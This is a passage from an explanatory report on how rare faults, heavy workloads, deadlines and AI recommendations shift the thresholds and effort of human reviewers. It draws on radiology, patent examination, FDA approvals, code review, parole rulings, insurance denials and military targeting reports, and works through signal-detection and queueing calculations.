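| False positives | 20% | 27% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| Criterion c | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The difference in missed cancers is statistically significant, but the difference in false positives is not. The last two rows come from applying the signal detection formulas to the pooled rates. Both values changed, so the threshold was not the only thing that shifted. If it had been, d′ would have stayed at 1.79, and radiologists who caught 70% of the cancers would have raised false alarms on about 10% of the normal cases, half the actual rate.

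Early stopping fits the figures better. Suppose the radiologists kept their laboratory threshold in the clinic but passed a fifth of the cases as normal before reaching anything suspicious. They would have caught 70% of the cancers and raised false alarms on about 22% of the normal cases, which is very close to what happened. Evans and colleagues do not report how long each reading took, so their data cannot show which explanation is right.

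The fall in sensitivity could also be due to chance, because the clinic figures come from only 50 readings of each kind. If all readings are independent, the gap in d′ is about 1.4 standard errors and the gap in c about 2.9, so the evidence for a laxer threshold is considerably stronger than the evidence for lower sensitivity. Pooling the decisions of 14 people also reduces the computed d′ if their thresholds differ, just as random variation in one person's threshold does.

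The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study and that their findings would not affect anyone's treatment. Evans and colleagues could not control who read which case in the clinic, so they treated the whole practice as a single observer. Only six of its members returned for the laboratory session. Restricting the clinic data to those six, or removing cases that a radiologist had already seen, did not change the pattern. Evans and colleagues also argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real, and that this should have reduced misses there. That argument is persuasive about effort, but it doesn't rule out differences in interruptions, pace or the attention people pay when they know somebody is checking.

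A cleaner experiment would be hard to run because radiologists would notice at once if a tenth of their screening patients had cancer, and a laboratory version with 1% cancer prevalence would require them to read thousands of normal images.

All 15 cancers missed in the clinic were visible to at least one radiologist in the laboratory, and all six radiologists found seven of them. Wolfe later suggested that rarity might account for about half of the errors in breast screening. The gap of 18 percentage points is 60% of the clinic's misses, so his estimate is plausible if rarity caused most of the gap. With d′ held at 1.79, the change in criterion alone would have raised the miss rate from 12% to 23%.

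### Sixty-two comparisons, and one exception

There is much more evidence from the laboratory that the threshold changes. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a low-prevalence condition, with targets in 1–30% of trials, and a condition with targets in 40–60%. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation. For the criterion, g was −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). The minus sign means that people were laxer when targets were rare. For sensitivity, g was 0.13, which was not reliably different from zero.

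The shift did not differ reliably between professionals and novices. It was larger when the two conditions differed more in prevalence, and larger by 0.97 on the same scale when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. Few reviewers get such feedback at work, so Caruso and colleagues warn that many laboratory studies may overstate the effect outside the laboratory.

Publication bias could inflate the average too. Shifts tended to be larger in smaller studies, which is the pattern expected if small studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues attribute this mainly to real differences between the experiments, and they note that they expect future results to fall between −3.50 and −0.10, entirely below zero. But they calculated that range from the same published studies, so any publication bias would affect it too. Fewer than half of about 140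 eligible comparisons had usable data. The direction of the effect looks secure, but its size looks much less certain. Prevalence was between 2% and 5% in most of the low-prevalence conditions and below 1% in only a few, though cancer screening and many AI review queues operate below 1%.

Reviewers may resist the effect when they know that a rare fault is serious. Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, asked ten radiologists and ten novices to find three kinds of lesion in lung scans. Bullae (air pockets that are usually harmless) appeared in 40% of the images, nodules that can be early cancers appeared in 8%, and obvious cancers appeared in 2%. The radiologists missed 4.3% of the bullae but only 1.5% of the obvious cancers. The novices missed 6.7% of the bullae and 11.5% of the obvious cancers, though this difference was not statistically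 significant.

This is encouraging, but the task was easier than most review. The lesions stood out from the background, and half the images contained one, so participants never got used to passing nearly everything. In ordinary practice, radiologists often leave a single bulla out of their reports, which may explain some of their misses.

### When rarity makes people stricter

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found a drift in the opposite direction. They showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The drift still occurred when participants were told that blue dots would become less common, and when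 they were asked to be consistent. Adding a $10 bonus for the five most consistent participants reduced the drift but did not prevent it.

One of the seven experiments closely resembles review work. Participants acted as members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 proposed studies. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants responded by rejecting more of the ambiguous ones.

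Feedback affects which way people's thresholds drift. In the 2021 experiments, Lyu and colleagues gave the same participants the dot task with and without feedback after each answer. The share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after 200 of the 600 trials. After the drop, participants called fewer dots blue when they got feedback and more dots blue when they didn't. A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, found the same effect. However, participants who did the no-feedback version second did not widen the category. They seemed to keep the lax threshold they had just learned with feedback.

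Lyu and colleagues propose that the threshold shifts according to what people can observe about their own performance. Suppose a reviewer with d′ = 2 and c = 0 judges 1,000 items. When half are faulty, the reviewer rejects 500 items, with 79 escaped errors and 79 false rejections. When 10% are faulty, the same threshold produces 227 rejections, with 16 escaped errors and 143 false rejections. A reviewer who gets feedback learns that nine mistakes in ten are false rejections and becomes laxer. Without feedback, the reviewer notices only that rejections have fallen by more than half, may suspect a lapse in vigilance, and becomes stricter.

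The radiologists in the clinic became laxer without feedback on every case, which seems to contradict this. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, suggest that people don't need feedback if they already know that targets are rare. Radiologists know roughly how few screening patients have cancer, whereas participants in the dot experiments didn't know the current rate and had no firm standard for "blue".

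Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe asked medical professionals and novices to identify blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia, without telling them how common these were. With feedback, both groups became laxer when blast cells became rarer, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group changed much. The researchers also report that the widening of categories is weaker and less consistent than the low-prevalence effect, especially where the right answer is fairly clear.

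Reviewers of AI output rarely learn the right answer for every item, but they have often heard how accurate the model is. On this evidence, knowing this could be enough to make them lax. Reviewers who don't know it, and who work to a vague standard such as "unhelpful" or "inappropriate", are more likely to become too strict. Workplace feedback is also usually partial, because complaints may reveal some missed errors but nobody learns about the sound items that reviewers rejected. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography task in which Kunar and colleagues found that feedback that overstates misses can make people too strict even when targets are rare.

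A threshold can also persist after the conditions that produced it have changed. In the blast-cell study, 12 novices first judged cells with feedback, ending with a long run in which 20% were blasts. When the share returned to 50% and feedback stopped, their criterion stayed at about 0.9 for all 120 trials. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, likewise found that people who had judged rare targets with feedback stayed laxer in the next block.

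### How much laxity rarity justifies

A laxer threshold may be appropriate, because the threshold that minimizes the expected harm from misses and false alarms also becomes laxer as faults become rarer. Evans and colleagues call the response to rarity "probably adaptive" in most circumstances, though perhaps not in cancer screening.

Suppose an escaped error is 7 times as bad as a false rejection. The reviewer should then reject an item only if it has at least a 1 in 8 chance of being faulty. For the reviewer with d′ = 2 and a queue with 5% faults, an item exactly at c = 0.5 has that chance. If the model improves and only 2.5% of items are faulty, an item that looks the same has about a 1 in 15 chance, and the reviewer should pass it. The best criterion rises to 0.86, which lowers the catch rate from 69% to 56%.

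When faults are rarer, it may also be sensible to stop examining each item earlier, if the time saved has a better use. Suppose an extra minute per item would reveal a tenth of the faults. Over 10,000 items, the reviewer would spend 3.3 hours for each additional fault found if 5% of the items are faulty, and 6.7 hours if 2.5% are.

These calculations show that some laxity is justified, but nobody has checked how much of the actual shift is. The meta-analysis measured only how far criteria moved. Evans and colleagues did not say how much worse one mistake is than the other, but a ratio can be worked out from their data. With cancer in 1% of cases, the clinic's threshold would be right if a missed cancer were about 80 times as bad as a false alarm. In the laboratory, the implied ratio is less than 2. A radiologist who applied the ratio of 80 there would have needed a criterion of about −2.45,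 which would have raised false alarms on 94% of the normal cases.

By this calculation, the radiologists changed their threshold too little between the two settings. This does not show that they were too strict in the clinic, because missing a cancer may well be more than 80 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman, and no patient depended on the laboratory readings. Showing that reviewers became too lax, and not just laxer, requires knowing how many times worse a missed error is than a false alarm, and few organisations have written that down.

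### When the model improves

Even a reviewer who adjusts the threshold perfectly will pass on only part of a model's improvement. The table assumes 10,000 items, d′ = 2 and a cost ratio of 7.

| Faulty before review | Best criterion | Catch rate | Escaped errors | Escaped errors if c stays at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 0.50 | 69% | 154 | 154 |
| 250 (2.5%) | 0.86 | 56% | 111 | 77 |
| 100 (1%) | 1.32 | 37% | 63 | 31 |
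| 50 (0.5%) | 1.67 | 25% | 37 | 15 |

Halving the model's errors reduces escaped errors by 28%, and a tenfold improvement reduces them about fourfold. False rejections also fall, from about 635 in the first row to about 307 in the second. If the reviewer had kept the criterion at 0.5, there would have been about 651. Compared with that fixed threshold, the laxer one lets through 34 more errors but avoids 344 false rejections, or about 10 for each extra escaped error. This trade is worthwhile if an escaped error is 7 times as bad as a false rejection, but not if it is 20 times as bad.

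A reviewer who raises the criterion too far can cancel the model's entire improvement. With 250 faults, a reviewer with a criterion of 1.3 misses 154, as many as before the model improved. A company that assumed a constant catch rate of 69% would expect the reviewer to miss 77.

The remaining errors may also be harder to detect, since developers tend to remove the obvious ones first. Suppose the number of errors halves but the reviewer's d′ for those that remain is only 1.5. At the same cost ratio, the best criterion is now about 1.15, and a reviewer using it misses 163 errors, more than the 154 missed when the model made twice as many. A reviewer who kept rejecting the same proportion of sound items as before would miss 125.

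The rejection rate is a poor guide to changes in either the fault rate or the threshold. At 5% faults and c = 0.5, the reviewer rejects 981 of the 10,000 items. If the faults halve while d′ stays at 2 and the threshold is unchanged, the number rejected falls only to 824, because most of the rejected items were sound to begin with. A reviewer who moves to the new optimal threshold rejects 446, while one who drifts the other way, to c = 0.25, rejects 1,223. The faults have halved in all three cases, but a manager who watched only the rejection rate might conclude that the model had improved slightly, improved greatly or become worse, depending on the reviewer's threshold.

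The danger is greatest when a model that has been reliable for months suddenly deteriorates. If an update raises the share of faulty items from 2.5% to 20%, the best criterion drops from 0.86 to −0.28. A reviewer who adopts the new criterion misses about 200 of the 2,000 faults. One who keeps the old criterion, as the novices did when blast cells became common again, misses nearly 900.

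## What workload, queues and deadlines do to the threshold

Reviewers need time to apply any threshold, and each item gets less of it as the queue grows. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit on careful review as

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of items that arrive in a period, L is the reviewer time each item needs at the depth the organisation wants, and C is the reviewer time available. Once V × L exceeds C, reviewers must leave some items unread or examine each one less thoroughly. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions and does not measure L or C in any particular office.

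If the load keeps growing, extra staff help only for a while. At growth of 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by 2.6 years. Growth can also be abrupt. Naito reports that Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Unless someone caps the caseload, reviewers have to spend less time on each item.

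### Twice the items in the same working day

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model what happens when it does. They assume that after a reviewer has spent r minutes on an AI-written draft, the probability that it still contains an undetected error is

p(r) = p∞ + (p0 − p∞)e^(−κr)

Here p0 is the probability of an error before review, and p∞ is the part of that probability that no amount of reviewing would remove. κ is the reviewer's skill at checking, so a reviewer with a higher κ catches more errors per minute. Reviewers catch the most errors in the first minutes because they find the easiest ones first.

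The table applies this formula with invented values of p∞ = 0.1, κ = 0.3 per minute and 420 minutes of review a day. Setting p0 to 1 restricts the formula to faulty items, so p(r) becomes the share of faults the reviewer misses. The counts cover 20 working days and assume 5% of items are faulty.

| Items a day | Minutes per item | Share of faults missed | Faults caught | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
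| 30 | 14 | 11% | 27 | 3 |
| 60 | 7 | 21% | 47 | 13 |
| 120 | 3.5 | 41% | 70 | 50 |
| 240 | 1.75 | 63% | 88 | 152 |

Going from 60 to 120 items roughly quadruples the escaped errors, because there are twice as many faults and the reviewer misses nearly twice the share of them. The reviewer also catches more faults, 70 instead of 47, so a manager who counts only caught faults would see a team getting more done. Naito makes the same point more generally, arguing that institutions respond to the errors they observe and that undetected errors can multiply without prompting any response.

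The reviewer with 120 items could instead read 60 of them for 7 minutes each and pass the rest unread. If all the items look equally risky, this misses 61% of the faults, compared with 41% when the reviewer spreads the day evenly. The comparison assumes that the first minutes spent on an item catch the most. If a reviewer needs two minutes to understand an item and finds nothing in that time, spreading the day evenly misses 67% and reading half the items misses 65%.

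Escaped errors can also return to the same team as corrections and complaints, as they do in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, and take reviewers' time away from new items. Suppose each escaped error later takes the team an hour to deal with. At 60 items a day, reviewers have 6.3 minutes per item and miss 24% of the faults. At 120 items, they have about 1.5 minutes and miss 68%, so the number of escaped errors rises almost sixfold instead of fourfold.

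### Why a busy queue makes each minute more expensive

So far the reviewer has simply divided the day by the number of items. Bartolucci and Vivo also ask how long a reviewer should spend on each item when other work is waiting. They use a standard result from queueing theory, in which the average wait is the product of three factors:

[ρ/(1 − ρ)] × [(1 + c²)/2] × average time per task

The first factor depends on ρ, the share of the team's capacity in use. This factor is 4 when the team is busy 80% of the time, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. In the second factor, c² measures how much the time per task varies (the variance divided by the square of the average).

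Because of the second factor, a tool can shorten the average task and still lengthen the queue. In one of their examples, a task takes an hour by hand, with little variation. With AI assistance it takes 51 minutes on average, but most tasks need only a half-hour review and a few come back needing hours of rework. If one task arrives every two hours on average, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes for manual work and 42 minutes with AI assistance. Under a heavier load, the wait is shorter with AI assistance.

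In a crowded queue, one more minute of review delays every task behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo call the cost of that delay θ. Let π be the reviewer's estimate, after a quick look, of the chance that a draft contains an error, and let K be the cost of an error that escapes. Reviewing for r minutes costs θr and leaves an expected loss of Kπe^(−κr), if we ignore errors that no review could find. Another minute is worth spending while it reduces the expected loss by more than θ. The reviewer should therefore skip every draft whose estimated risk is below

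π* = θ/(κK)

and should spend the following time on a riskier one:

r* = (1/κ) × ln(π/π*)

Suppose that κ is 0.3 per minute and an escaped error does as much harm as losing 100 minutes of work. On a quiet day, a minute of review delays nothing else, so θ = 1 and π* is 3.3%. A draft with a 20% risk gets 6 minutes of review, and one with a 5% risk gets 1.4 minutes. On a busy day, each minute of review also causes two minutes of delay elsewhere, so θ = 3 and π* is 10%. The 20% draft now gets 2.3 minutes and the 5% draft gets none, so the reviewer checks fewer drafts and spends less time on each.

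The two formulas imply that every draft the reviewer checks ends up with the same remaining risk, π*, however suspicious it looked at first. This risk is 3.3% on the quiet day and 10% on the busy one.

A riskier mix of drafts can make the reviewer more selective. In another numerical example, Bartolucci and Vivo keep the arrival rate fixed and make high-risk drafts more common. These drafts take longer to check, so the queue becomes more congested, the reviewer's time becomes scarcer, and π* rises from about 11% to about 33%. The cost formula from signal detection theory leaves out the reviewer's time, so it moves the threshold the other way, making it stricter when faults become more common.

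The threshold π* determines whether the reviewer looks at an item at all, so it is a form of stopping point. It does not determine how much evidence of a fault should lead to a rejection. Skipping items this way is rational only if K includes everyone's losses. A reviewer whose team never deals with escaped errors has reason to set K too low, and will then skip more items than the organisation or its customers would want.

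All of this is theoretical, and Bartolucci and Vivo chose their parameters for illustration without observing any reviewers. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives a similar rule with a fixed penalty per unit of time and tests it on an AI model checking figures in short business briefs. The AI model checked more when the prompt stated a higher error rate, as predicted. But it switched between checking almost nothing and checking everything, whereas under the formula checking time would increase gradually. Human reviewers may differ from both the formula and the AI model.

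### Patent examiners with half the hours

The best field evidence comes from the US Patent Office, which gives examiners fewer hours per application each time they move up a pay grade. An examiner of artificial intelligence inventions gets 45.1 hours at grade GS-7 and 23.4 at GS-14. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) compares each examiner's decisions across grades, using more than 1.1 million applications and about 9,000 examiners.

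Patent examiners' grant rates rose with every promotion. At GS-14, examiners granted 18.6 percentage points more of their applications than at GS-7, or 10.3 points more after Frakes and Wasserman controlled for years of experience. The average grant rate was 68%. US law makes granting easier than rejecting, because examiners must allow an application unless they can explain why it fails, and an allowance needs almost no justification.

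Examiners seem to have stopped searching earlier. To reject an invention as obvious, an examiner usually has to find several older documents and explain why a specialist would have combined them. These rejections take longer than other kinds, and they declined most consistently. Their share of all rejections fell by 5 percentage points, from an average of 45%. The share of cited documents found by the examiner rather than the applicant also fell by about 5 points, but only by 2 after accounting for experience. Rejections on other grounds levelled off but did not decline, whereas a general loosening of the threshold should have reduced them too.

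To judge the quality of the additional patents, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices spend more on each application. The share of US patents that both foreign offices also allowed was 7 percentage points lower for those granted at GS-14 than for those granted at GS-7. This drop in the average may understate how weak the additional patents are. Suppose an examiner used to grant 60 applications in 100, half of which both foreign offices allowed, and now grants 70, of which they allow 43%. Both offices allow about 30 in each case, so none of the ten additional patents would have passed both. The starting figures of 60 and one half are invented, and foreign decisions are an imperfect guide to what a US examiner with more time would have decided.

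Lack of time fits the evidence better than lighter supervision does, although promotion also brings more independence and examiners could be granting more because fewer people check their work. The formal rules on supervision change only at the last two promotions, but grant rates rose at the earlier ones as well. Grant rates also tended to fall again the longer an examiner stayed at the same grade. For supervision to explain that, supervisors would have to relax at each promotion and then gradually become more demanding. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that informal supervision may have become lighter. They estimate that giving all examiners the hours of a GS-7 examiner would result in 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year.

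### Drugs approved just before the deadline

A deadline can leave too little time for one case even when the total workload is manageable. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that approves medicines, and the agency has aimed to decide within fixed periods. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the target is to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs, but no law requires the FDA to meet it.

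Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of these deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), they used approval times for all new molecular entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. Approvals bunched up just before the deadlines. MM+M, a trade magazine, reported that since 1993 the FDA had approved 97 drugs in the last two months before a deadline, and that 14% of them later showed serious safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 other drugs.

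These percentages correspond to about 14 drugs in the first group and six or seven in the second. With so few cases, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to more than 10. FDA staff disputed the study's data in a letter to the journal. Carpenter and other colleagues found the same pattern in a 2012 analysis.

Haste is one explanation, but the drugs themselves may also have differed. A drug with convincing evidence can win approval early, while reviewers may argue over a doubtful one until the deadline. If that were the only cause, drugs approved after the deadline should have been at least as troublesome, but Relias Media's *News Briefs* reports the four- to five-fold difference relative to both earlier and later approvals. Reviewers who missed the deadline may have used the extra time to resolve their doubts, which would support haste as the cause. The fees are a less likely cause,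 because companies paid them whether approval came early or late.

We cannot tell from the figures whether the reviewers accepted weaker evidence of safety, stopped before finding a problem, or became worse at recognising one under pressure. To tell these apart, we would also need to know how many safe drugs they turned down, but nobody can observe the safety record of a drug that never reached the market.

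### A target of twice as much code

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output by the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone has accepted into a program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average developer produced about twice as many.

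Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at about 50%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

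For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. The number without human review rose from 11 to 99, and the number with a reviewer's comment rose from 39 to 65. Most of the increase in pull requests with comments came from having more reviewers. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment. Each reviewer seems to have had a roughly fixed capacity for detailed review and to have given the rest of the queue a lighter check or none.

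This is evidence that reviewers stopped earlier, at least for the changes that nobody read. Approval without comment is harder to interpret, since a reviewer may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong. The study doesn't measure how much evidence of a fault reviewers required or how well they recognised faults. Some of the shift was also deliberate, because late in the period the company began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval.

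The pressure on reviewers came from the total volume of pull requests, and they do not seem to have been especially lenient towards AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments, took about 20% longer from first human review to merging and were no less likely to get a human review.

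He and colleagues describe the share of pull requests that developers merged as essentially flat, although they report in a footnote that it fell from 91% to 85%. This share, like any rejection rate, is weak evidence of where the threshold is. If the hypothetical reviewer with d′ = 2 relaxes from c = 0.5 to c = 1 while the share of faulty items rises from 5% to about 16%, the number of rejections stays the same, but escaped errors increase about fivefold.

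Signs of trouble after merging are more informative. If much more faulty code were getting through, developers should have had to undo more changes, but the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one declined slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same part of the codebase. These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but they cannot rule out undiscovered security holes or code that will be hard to maintain in two years. Developers also have to notice a fault before they can undo the change, and they may notice fewer faults when fewer people read the code.

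The company was unusually favourable to AI and had a public target, so other firms may differ. Still, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human comments per thousand lines of code also fell across 224 organisations developing AI or running AI projects, for changes made both with and without AI. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI had received no review or comment from anyone else, but this figure does not show whether workload was the reason.

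### The parole judges and the missing lawyers

The most famous and most disputed evidence that long sessions change decisions comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after a break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions had worn the judges down, so they fell back on the easier answer, refusal.

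In a reply published the same year, Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard wrote that the order of cases was not random. The parole board tried to finish one prison's cases before each break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. These prisoners won about 15% of their cases, compared with 35% for those with a lawyer. Danziger and colleagues answered that the decline remained when they controlled for legal representation.

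Andreas Glöckner raised a different problem in 2016. The judges took about seven minutes to grant a request and about five to refuse one, so if they put off a case that looked too long to finish before lunch, the last cases in each session would mostly be quick refusals. His simulations showed that this planning could produce part of the decline without any fatigue, and he concluded that the original study had overestimated the effect.

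These criticisms make it unsafe to use the study to estimate how quickly a threshold drifts during a session, though the judges' mood and energy may still have had some influence. The parole data also can't be used to separate the threshold from sensitivity, because nobody knows which prisoners the judges should have released.

If fatigue did affect the judges, it made them reject more requests, while the hurried patent examiners became more lenient. Both groups moved towards the decision that required less work. Pressure may therefore lead reviewers to reject more sound items, rather than approve more flawed ones, in an office where every approval needs a written justification and a refusal needs only a signature.

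### Denials in bulk at Cigna

A case from health insurance shows how much the default matters. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported in March 2023 on a system called PxDx at Cigna, a large US health insurer. The system compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments that Cigna would pay for, and passed any claim that did not match to a company doctor to sign a denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

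Here the doctors were reviewing proposed denials, and a faulty item was a denial of a claim that Cigna should have paid. Making 300,000 decisions takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each and would take 10,000 hours at two minutes each. If the figures are right, the doctors had a stopping point close to zero, and their threshold for evidence hardly mattered because they saw almost no evidence. Calling this drift would be misleading, since the process was designed to work in batches.

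Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for common, low-cost services and doesn't use AI. It also said that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. Patients can still be billed, though, and must appeal if they want Cigna to reconsider. Patients sued in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

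### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call reported on Lavender, a system that the Israeli army allegedly used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Their account relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that early in the war the system had marked as many as 37,000 people. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it and handled dozens a day. Often the only check was that the target was a man.

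The officers also said that the army had tested a sample of several hundred names, found about 90% of them correct, and then approved wide use of the list. If so, everyone involved could expect about one name in ten to be wrong. Checking whether the target is male catches only errors in which the system has confused a man with a woman. It can't show whether the man was a militant, which was the most important question, and a stricter threshold on the same check would not have helped. The reviewers thus reportedly stopped very early and applied a much narrower standard than the one they were supposed to use.

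The Israeli army denied this account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful. Officers could still have spent only 20 seconds on a check despite those rules, so the denial does not settle how long they spent. The public evidence is still mainly anonymous testimony and the army's general statement of procedure. Records of how long officers spent on each target, what they looked at and how often they refused would allow a direct test, but the army has not released them.

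## What machine recommendations and repeated approvals do to the threshold

A reviewer who sees an item on its own has to decide whether it is right. If an AI system has already recommended passing it, the reviewer can look for a reason to object instead, and most items offer none at first glance. This takes less work, and a reviewer who is still unsure can simply follow the recommendation. When the AI recommends rejection, the reviewer looks for a reason to pass the item. The same reviewer can therefore become laxer on items the AI recommends passing and stricter on items it recommends rejecting.

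Some of this movement is sensible, because a recommendation from a competent system is evidence about the item. Signal detection theory gives its proper size. Let L be the share of faulty items that the AI flags, divided by the share of sound items that it flags. A flag multiplies the odds of a fault by L, so the reviewer's best criterion falls by

ln(L)/d′

For the classifier in the earlier example, L is 5.3, so a reviewer with d′ = 2 should shift the threshold by 0.83. If the classifier had flagged 60% of faulty items and 40% of sound ones, L would be 1.5 and the right shift would be only 0.2. A more able reviewer should shift the threshold less, since d′ is in the denominator. The calculation again assumes independent mistakes. A reviewer who doesn't know L has to guess how far to move the threshold.

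### Less evidence at the same accuracy

In the word-puzzle experiment by Benk and Miller, the AI was right 70% of the time. Participants solved ten training puzzles with feedback and then ten test puzzles without it. One group worked alone. Three groups saw a recommendation: one saw only that, one also got an explanation and cues about the AI's uncertainty, and one also got tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation.

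In the study, a hit means spotting a theme that is really there, so a lower criterion means saying "present" on less evidence. Of the three designs with a recommendation, the one with an explanation lowered the criterion most, by 0.34. In the group that explored the evidence without a recommendation, it fell by only 0.09, which could be chance. A lower criterion makes reviewers stricter if the theme stands for a fault, but laxer if it stands for a match they are supposed to confirm. The experiment is evidence that recommendations move the threshold, but it doesn't show that reviewers will let more errors through.

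A shift of this size can be easy to miss in accuracy figures. If someone with d′ = 1 and a criterion of 0.5 lowers the criterion by 0.34, they find 63% of the themes instead of 50%, and report a theme in 25% of the puzzles without one instead of 16%. If half the puzzles contain a theme, accuracy rises from 67% to 69%.

The groups with a bare recommendation or an explanation lowered their thresholds further between training and test. Benk and Miller suggest that recommendations act as a "moving anchor", but feedback also stopped when the test began, which could explain the fall. The fall was statistically significant in these two groups but not in the others, which doesn't prove that the groups differ. People with a bare recommendation also decided fastest, taking 28.9 seconds on average, compared with 48.5 seconds for those who explored the evidence without a recommendation. They may have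 stopped looking at the evidence earlier, as well as needing less of it to decide.

Pooling all the answers can also lower the measured criterion when someone uses the AI's advice sensibly. Suppose a person with d′ = 1 and c = 1 trusts the AI exactly as much as its 70% record warrants. By the formula above, they should lower their criterion by 0.85 when the AI reports a theme and raise it by 0.85 when it reports none. If half the puzzles had a theme, the pooled answers would give a criterion of 0.72, even though the two shifts are equal and opposite. The computed d′ would also rise, from 1 to 1.31. Benk and Miller found no reliable difference in sensitivity between the designs, so sensible use of the advice is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Calculating a separate criterion for each kind of recommendation would help to settle the question.

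Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices to the machine's recommendation. Their experts were members of the public who knew more about this kind of puzzle, and that knowledge predicted sensitivity but not the criterion. Showing equal susceptibility would require comparing how far the recommendation moved the criterion in people with more and less knowledge. We also can't infer much about professionals with years of practice from a study of puzzle knowledge.

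### The AI's pass mark becomes the screeners' pass mark

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested AI recommendations on real applications to MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social entrepreneurs and screens out about half the entries before outside judges see them. The 228 evaluators included 72 Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates; the other 156 were students or recent graduates. They screened 48 health proposals, with a 2.5-minute countdown for each. Every evaluator worked under two of three conditions: no AI, pass-or-fail recommendations from GPT-4 (a language model since surpassed by newer ones), or the same recommendations with written reasons.

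| | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI overall | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Failed a proposal that the AI failed | 38% | about 60% | 65% |
| Passed a proposal that the AI passed | 78% | 88% | 88% |

Screeners became stricter with proposals the AI had failed and more lenient with those it had passed. The first effect was larger, and the AI had failed 28 of the 48 proposals. At these rates, someone screening the whole set would fail about 15 proposals without the AI, 19 with its recommendations alone and 21 when it also gave reasons.

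That increase depends on a setting in the software. The AI scored each proposal on five criteria, and the researchers made it fail any proposal that scored below 75% on any of them, because the organisers wanted to screen out more than half. Lane and colleagues call this cut-off "somewhat arbitrary". With a lower cut-off, the AI would have recommended failing fewer proposals, and the screeners would probably have failed fewer too. The cut-off influenced how strict the screeners were, although none of them had chosen it.

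Written reasons mattered mainly on subjective criteria. When the AI failed a proposal for poor quality or for being incomplete or unintelligible, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often if they saw reasons. On factual criteria, such as whether a prototype existed, reasons had no detectable effect. Screeners can look for a prototype in the application, but they have little way to check a well-written judgment about quality.

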